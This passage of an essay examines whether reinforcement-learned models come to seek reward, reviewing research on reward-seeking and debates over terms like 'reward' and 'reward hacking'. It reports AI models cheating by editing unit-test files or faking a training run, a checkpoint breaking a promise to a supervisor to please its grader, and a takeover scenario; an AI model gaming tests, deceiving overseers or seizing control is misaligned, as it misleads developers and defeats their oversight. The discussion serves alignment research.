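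The boundary can also be hard to draw. One commenter described an AI that had to minimize the time a function took, and overwrote the timer so that it returned zeros. This falsifies the measurement but leaves the reward function unchanged. Another commenter classed the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* has a separate category for tampering with inputs, alongside specification gaming. Turner's third condition mentions deceiving the process that assigns reward, which a false timer seems to do. By that wording, the timer case could count as evidence against Turner, even though many people would call it specification gaming.

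### Theories of reward-seeking in 2026

Research in 2026 has mostly used a broader term, "reward-seeking", for systems guided by what they think will be rewarded. In January, *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argued that reward is only one of several similar things an AI could pursue. An AI might want high reward for the whole episode, high return on its current action, or to be the model that developers deploy.

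The return on an action is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones discounted:

G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

Saying that an AI "wants reward" is ambiguous even when nobody is tampering with anything. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 now or 1.2 in two steps, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The later reward adds only 0.97 to the return, so an agent that wants the highest discounted return takes the 1. An agent that wants the highest total reward for the episode waits for the 1.2. The two agents behave identically if there is no discounting and the only reward comes at the end, as is usual for language models. An AI that wants to be deployed, by contrast, might give up reward to achieve that.

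*Physics of RL*, posted in March, presents a mathematical model of when training should favour reward-seeking over task-specific skills. It divides an AI's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. Each approach improves with practice, and some of the improvement transfers to other tasks.

The REINFORCE update helps show why transfer matters. Suppose a model reasons about reward in 1% of its attempts at a task, and succeeds 60% of the time when it does and 50% when it doesn't. The average push towards reward-seeking is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.001 per update. That is slow, and task-specific skill may close the gap in success rates first. But if the push transferred fully across 25 tasks, it would total about 0.025, the same as for a model that reasons about reward in half its attempts at a single task.

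In the model, more diverse training therefore makes reward-seeking more likely, even if it starts out rare. This is Turner's 2022 worry about broad training in mathematical form. The result assumes, among other things, that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as other skills. Nobody has yet checked these assumptions in a real language model. In the comments, the author explained that "reward-seeking" here means thinking about the grading process and optimizing for that, whatever the AI takes reward to be. A reward-seeker in this sense could behave exactly as intended.

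### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The most direct experiment, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), tested whether a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about its grader, the automated process that scores its work. The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If each copy then writes the kind of code its supposed grader rewards, that is evidence of reward-seeking. The documents never describe how AIs behave, so a model can't just imitate behaviour it read about in them.

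The researchers applied this to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from an o3 training run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Preferences within pairs without the grader changed much less.

They also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the task. When the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. With these preferences swapped, it did so 9% of the time. The figures for the early checkpoint were 40% and 24%. In log-odds, the scale the researchers used for coding style, the gap between the two conditions grew from about 0.7 to 4.2.

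Redwood had trained two models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and both had learned to cheat by editing the unit-test files. These models gave similar results. On short Python tasks, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

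This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it thinks its grader wants. The main weakness is that the trend comes from a single training run. The invented documents could also have changed the models in other ways, although that wouldn't easily explain why the effect grew mainly when the grader was involved. The measure also doesn't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. It therefore leaves open Turner's claim about what agents value intrinsically.

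The result doesn't meet Turner's criterion either. In the promise test, breaking the promise finishes the task, so the model never has to choose between the task and the reward. In one transcript that comes closer to meeting the criterion, a user asked for a random odd number, and a late checkpoint gave an even one because stray metadata indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. But the researchers hand-picked that transcript, and the model didn't interfere with the scoring. Redwood's cheating models come closest to meeting the third condition, since the unit tests decided their reward. But it is unclear whether editing those tests counts as influencing the signal, which is the timer problem again. The experiment also measured the models' coding style and didn't test whether they would give up a task for reward.

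Evidence from inside the models is also mixed. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has internal representations of its grader, and that suppressing them lowers its reward in training. Anthropic also found that this changed mostly superficial habits of style and presentation, and that the representations were less active in ordinary use.

A critic on LessWrong accepted that models adapt to what they think a grader wants, but thought many of their bad habits in everyday use look more like reflexes. When a user objects to a habit, the model will agree and then continue it. If it were flexibly trying to please whoever was judging it, it should stop. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) takes a middle position, describing current misalignment as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking.

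*Fitness-Seekers* proposes an experiment that would come much closer to Turner's criterion. In an "honest test", developers give an AI real control of its weights and training process inside an isolated container, tell it that they have done so, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. Convincing the AI of this would be difficult. Redwood Research warns that an AI may expect the developers to interrupt it and train the behaviour away, and that training against the results could teach it to distrust the next test.

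## Does correcting the words correct the reasoning?

Much of the dispute over reward-seeking has been about what somebody meant by a word. In February 2024, Turner wrote in *Dreams of AI alignment* that this was a general problem in the field. The post lists about twenty terms that, in his view, lead people to conclusions nobody has argued for. For example, "reward" suggests something the system likes, and "agent" suggests a will of its own, though researchers often call a system an agent only because they trained it with reinforcement learning.

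"Discount rate" is a less obvious example. The discount factor γ is a setting in the training program, though the term sounds like a description of the system's patience. The trained system may not weigh the future according to γ, or weigh it at all.

### McDermott's renaming test

Turner took the idea from Drew McDermott's *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), a memo that criticized AI researchers for naming parts of their programs after what they hoped the parts would do. A researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and seeing if anyone could still be persuaded that it understands something. He also suggested names that describe the mechanism, such as NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, lists these "wishful mnemonics" among the memo's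 three main targets. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later used the phrase for a fallacy in modern thinking about AI, as *wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts.

Yudkowsky's *Truly Part of You* repeats one of McDermott's examples. A program stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two labels, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. If someone renames the second label to G1073, the program runs exactly as before, but it no longer seems to know anything about happiness.

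McDermott accepted naming things by their purpose in ordinary programming, where people already know how to do the task, but he objected to names that describe an ability nobody yet knows how to build.

The same test works on the REINFORCE update:

Δθ = α · G0034 · ∇log π(a|s)

Nobody would conclude from this line that the trained policy wants G0034, so the formula alone doesn't support the conclusion that the policy wants reward either. But renaming reward can't show that this conclusion is false. Gwern's recurrent network receives its past rewards as input and would use those numbers to choose a lever whatever they were called.

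### Does the case for AI risk depend on the word "reward"?

Turner's modest claim is that such words mislead some people. He also makes a much stronger claim in the post, that a lot of the case for accidental harm from AI comes down to "a set of subtle word games". Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, accepted the modest claim, though he thought the terms do little harm to people with enough technical experience. He rejected the strong claim and pointed out that evidence for the modest one is hardly evidence for it. Turner replied that he hadn't meant the post to support the strong claim and was only mentioning another of his beliefs.

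Greenblatt asked whether Ajeya Cotra's argument, a scenario in which ordinary training methods lead to an AI takeover, amounted to word games. Turner thought a substantial part of it did. He argued that without the word "reward", it is harder to justify singling out particular guesses about what a trained system will pursue in the long run. Greenblatt answered that the argument would be just as good if Cotra had written about whatever training reinforced instead of "reward".

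It helps to try the substitution on a simplified version of the argument:

1. People rate an AI's work, and training reinforces whatever they rate highly.
2. Sometimes deceiving the raters gets a higher rating than honest work, so training sometimes reinforces deception.
3. The AI comes to pursue reward.
4. Once it is powerful enough, it can get more reward by taking control from people.

With the new wording, step 3 is the claim that the AI comes to pursue what was reinforced. That could mean high ratings, pleasing people, finishing tasks, or a collection of habits with no single goal. Step 4 follows from only some of these. The new wording therefore shows that step 3 needs support, but it doesn't refute the argument.

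Cotra had anticipated some of this. She acknowledges that "maximize reward" is ambiguous but argues that, in her scenario, a coup would eventually be the best move under most interpretations. People can dispute that claim about the world without correcting anyone's vocabulary, and Greenblatt did dispute it. He thought it very unlikely that an AI would care about a number in a data centre, and suggested that a second copy of the model, trained on labelled examples of bad behaviour, might catch dangerous actions.

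Greenblatt makes the stronger case in this exchange. Showing that an argument depends on a word game requires finding a step that fails when the word is replaced, but Turner found only a step that becomes harder to defend. The version of the post now on Turner's website omits the strong claim.

### Objections to policing vocabulary

One commenter thought Turner should criticize arguments rather than word choice. The commenter was sure that by "expectation" they meant "weighted average over a probability distribution", and didn't want to add a disclaimer each time to show that they weren't attributing an inner life to software. If someone uses a loaded term to reach a wrong conclusion, a critic can spell out what the term means and show the mistake. Until someone reaches such a conclusion, it seems fair to assume that they aren't confused.

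Turner replied that he mostly does this already. He had recently discussed "optimal policies" at length without correcting anybody. He said he had listened to people's wording, talked with them, and found mistakes that matched the wording before concluding that many of them were confused. He also stressed that his advice was mainly for private thought and that people could keep using the usual terms with each other.

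Turner maintained that loose language is some evidence of loose reasoning. The strength of that evidence depends on how many people use the same language without being confused. Suppose 30% of researchers are confused about reward, and 90% of those say that "RL agents maximize reward". If 60% of the others say it too, because it is the textbook phrase, then hearing it raises the chance that a speaker is confused only from 30% to about 39%. So for standard terms, most of the evidence that a speaker is confused has to come from the conversation that follows.

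Another commenter worried that precise-sounding replacements hide how little anyone understands. Turner had suggested thinking of "optimal" as the set of actions with the highest expected utility given some entity's beliefs. The commenter asked whether a utility function is the right way to model an agent, and how anyone would know that a system has beliefs. This is a good objection, and another problem with the replacement is that "utility" is on Turner's own list of suspect words.

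Even a single-word replacement can mislead. Someone proposed "converged" for a policy that training has stopped changing. Turner disliked the word because it seemed to imply that the optimal policy was inevitable. A commenter replied that convergence in mathematics only means getting ever closer to some limit, which need not be the best or only one, and Turner agreed. He had read more into a technical term than its definition contains, which is the mistake he warns about in his post.

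Another suggestion was to ask for a concrete example instead of a longer definition. If someone says that "unbounded optimization wants to take over the world" and is asked for an example, they might describe a powerful AI that wants to make as many left shoes as possible, and so turns every spare resource into shoes. The listener can then doubt that anything like current AI would "want" shoes in that way, and both people will know what they disagree about. Long substitute phrases make this harder, because they use up the working memory needed to follow the argument. But Turner thought that with practice a long phrase becomes a single idea.

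The example method looks more useful in conversation, though it doesn't fully solve the problem. A commenter who liked it had found that people rarely manage it when told to, and that their "concrete" examples often contain more suggestive words. The shoe example still uses "wants", but it describes a particular machine, so people can ask what wanting would involve for that machine.

### What Bengio meant by "maximize"

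Some commenters thought these confusions were mostly confined to newcomers. Turner's best-known counterexample is Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. In his December 2023 talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, Bengio described an AI that understands reward as people pressing "+1" on a keyboard. He said it might seize the keyboard and then resist anyone who tried to stop it, and he cited a paper by Michael Cohen and co-authors in support.

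An audience member asked how likely reinforcement learning is to produce an agent that maximizes reward. "Right now, I would say not," Bengio answered, adding that he didn't know about systems one, three or five years away. A questioner then objected that Cohen's results apply only if the trained network already cares about reward. Bengio said that having something to maximize was the whole point of maximizing. When the questioner doubted that RL does that, Bengio asked, "You don't think that RL maximizes reward?" The questioner said no, and Bengio said he didn't understand and suggested talking later.

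The questioner is unnamed in the transcript, but Turner has said that he questioned Bengio at an alignment workshop and that Bengio was incredulous. Turner later sent him the 2022 essay, and Bengio disagreed with that too.

A reader of Turner's account suspected a misunderstanding. Bengio may have meant that training searches for a policy with high reward, while Turner meant that the resulting policy needn't care about reward. Turner was fairly sure that Bengio was talking about trained policies, because Bengio had cited Cohen's paper, which is about what such policies would do. According to Turner, Bengio later seemed to back down, but in a way that didn't fit his slides.

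Both descriptions of reinforcement learning can be true at once. In the earlier example of a policy with two actions and a single logit, if the first action gets a reward of 1 and the second gets a reward of 0, each rewarded update brings the expected reward closer to 1. The training process therefore maximizes reward in the ordinary mathematical sense. But the policy is a single number with no information about reward, and it isn't trying to maximize anything.

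Turner was right that the keyboard scenario is about a trained system, so the disagreement wasn't only about words. But Bengio had just said that current methods probably don't produce reward maximizers, which is close to Turner's view. The remaining factual question was whether future systems would be different, and the exchange broke down before they reached it. If Turner was the questioner, his wording was also ambiguous. "RL doesn't maximize reward" is false as a claim about the training process, and "the trained network doesn't pursue reward" would have been much harder to misunderstand. One researcher who commented on the 2022 essay avoids the problem by referring to the target of the algorithm or the policy, never the target of the "RL agent".

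### Two meanings of "reward hacking"

The Bengio exchange shows a word getting in the way of a conversation. With "reward hacking", the worry is that a word could lead developers to try the wrong remedy. In March 2026, *Confusion around the term reward hacking* argued that people use the phrase for two problems that often occur together but don't have to:

- **Misspecified-reward exploitation:** training reinforces behaviour that scores well under the reward function but that the developers didn't want. For example, a robot that should stack a red Lego brick on a blue one learns to flip the red brick over.
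- **Task gaming:** a model cheats on a task that someone has given it in a prompt. METR, an organization that tests AI models, asked o1-preview to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The model eventually changed the script to copy the reference model and add random noise to its weights, so that it looked as if training had taken place.

The 2026 post distinguishes behaviour that exploits a fault in the reward used for training from behaviour that exploits a fault in a task set afterwards. Turner's 2025 distinction depends instead on whether a system values reward for its own sake. Neither the robot nor o1-preview needs to value reward at all. A model that learns to flatter people because its training reward favours flattery exploits the first kind of fault but not the second.

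METR noted that its tests give the model no reward, and traced the cheating to earlier training. The 2026 post calls that explanation plausible but unproven. A model might have learned persistence from sound rewards and then carried it too far. Training on documents about reward hacking can also make a model cheat, and so can training on its own attempts at a task, even when every outcome label is correct.

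The remedy depends on why the model cheats. If faulty tests taught it to cheat, developers should repair the tests. Otherwise, repairing them may not be enough, and developers might also have to make the model more willing to report that it failed. The dangers differ too. Training on a faulty reward can produce anything from overuse of the word "genuinely" to deception. Task gaming is usually a nuisance, but a model that games its measures of success might do worse at alignment research than at making AI more capable, where success is harder to fake.

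Byrnes would also reserve the terms for behaviour that actually scores well on some objective. If a user writes "Please debug the code. Don't cheat" and o3 deletes a failing test, Byrnes doesn't see what specification o3 has gamed, because it disobeyed the one it was given. A researcher who disagreed found it odd that the same behaviour would need a different name depending on whether someone later used the score for training. Byrnes's usage gives more information about causes, but an evaluator can use the other to describe what a model did without knowing how its developers trained it.

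This is a better case for careful wording than most of the terms on Turner's list, because the two meanings call for different actions. But the post doesn't identify a developer who chose the wrong remedy because of the word. Its closest example is a paper that explains specification gaming with cases from training, then shows language models cheating at chess without examining the models' training. According to the post, the paper's authors didn't confuse the two meanings, though a reader easily could.

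### The evidence that wording matters

Most of the evidence that these words do harm is personal testimony. Turner estimates that he lost about 3,000 hours to such word games. In 2025, when people said that "reward hacking" had refuted one of his essays, he drafted a post conceding that some of its predictions had failed, before remembering that the essay was about something else. He blamed the word "reward". He had thought about that word as much as anyone, which suggests that knowing about the problem gives limited protection.

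In a review, the researcher Olli Järviniemi gave the most detailed account of being helped. He had learned the vocabulary of inner alignment from the 2019 paper and could repeat it, but said he didn't understand the idea until he read Turner's 2022 essay. He wrote that the pleasant associations of "reward" had fooled him, though one might think they would fool nobody. He later retracted the review, partly because he was unsure of the technical details and partly to conform with people who disagreed with Turner. He then decided he had overreacted and restored it.

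When he restored it, Järviniemi added that he considered reward-seeking behaviour very likely, and gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating on unit tests as an example. Turner calls that specification gaming and says the essay was never about it. So Järviniemi, who credits the essay with clearing up his thinking, still uses its central term differently from Turner. The essay's title, "Reward is not the optimization target", is itself suggestive. Järviniemi also worried that his original review could leave people thinking that models are unlikely to behave as if they were optimizing for reward. Another critic called the essay harmful for a similar reason, saying readers come away believing far more than it established.

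These accounts make the modest claim believable, but they can't show how common the problem is or whether new words would fix it. People who already reason loosely may prefer loose words, in which case changing the words would do little to improve their reasoning. Turner was also judging other people's reasoning on questions where he disagreed with them. A better test would give two groups of researchers the same argument, worded with "reward" for one group and "reinforcement" for the other, and compare what they predict a trained system will do.

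### A standard for the word "objective"

A LessWrong post from January 2023 proposed a different test for definitions of "objective" in arguments for AI risk, which is that a definition should be both probable and predictive. It is probable if there is a good argument that the systems people build will have an objective in that sense, and predictive if knowing a system's objective helps to predict what the system will do in new situations.

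Many definitions meet only one of these conditions. If "its objective is reward" means that the system behaved in training in ways that earned high reward, the claim is probable, since training selects for such behavior, but it predicts little. In the maze where the goal is the only red object, a system that seeks the goal and a system that seeks red things both fit this definition, but they will behave differently if someone paints the goal blue. If the phrase instead means that the system will plan to raise its reward signal in any situation, the claim predicts a great deal, including tampering, but Turner and his critics dispute whether ordinary training produces such a system.

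This makes the charge of playing word games more precise. An argument fails if it relies on the first definition of "objective" to show that AIs will have objectives, and on the second to show that those objectives are dangerous. Replacing the word with G0034 wouldn't fix the argument, because a writer could also switch between two meanings of G0034. A writer who states one definition and keeps to it can still use "objective".

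The standard is demanding, and familiar ideas about people may not help to meet it. When someone says that Alice is trying to advance in her career, listeners understand that she has other concerns and won't do just anything for a promotion. They understand this from long experience with people, but they have much less experience with AI systems.
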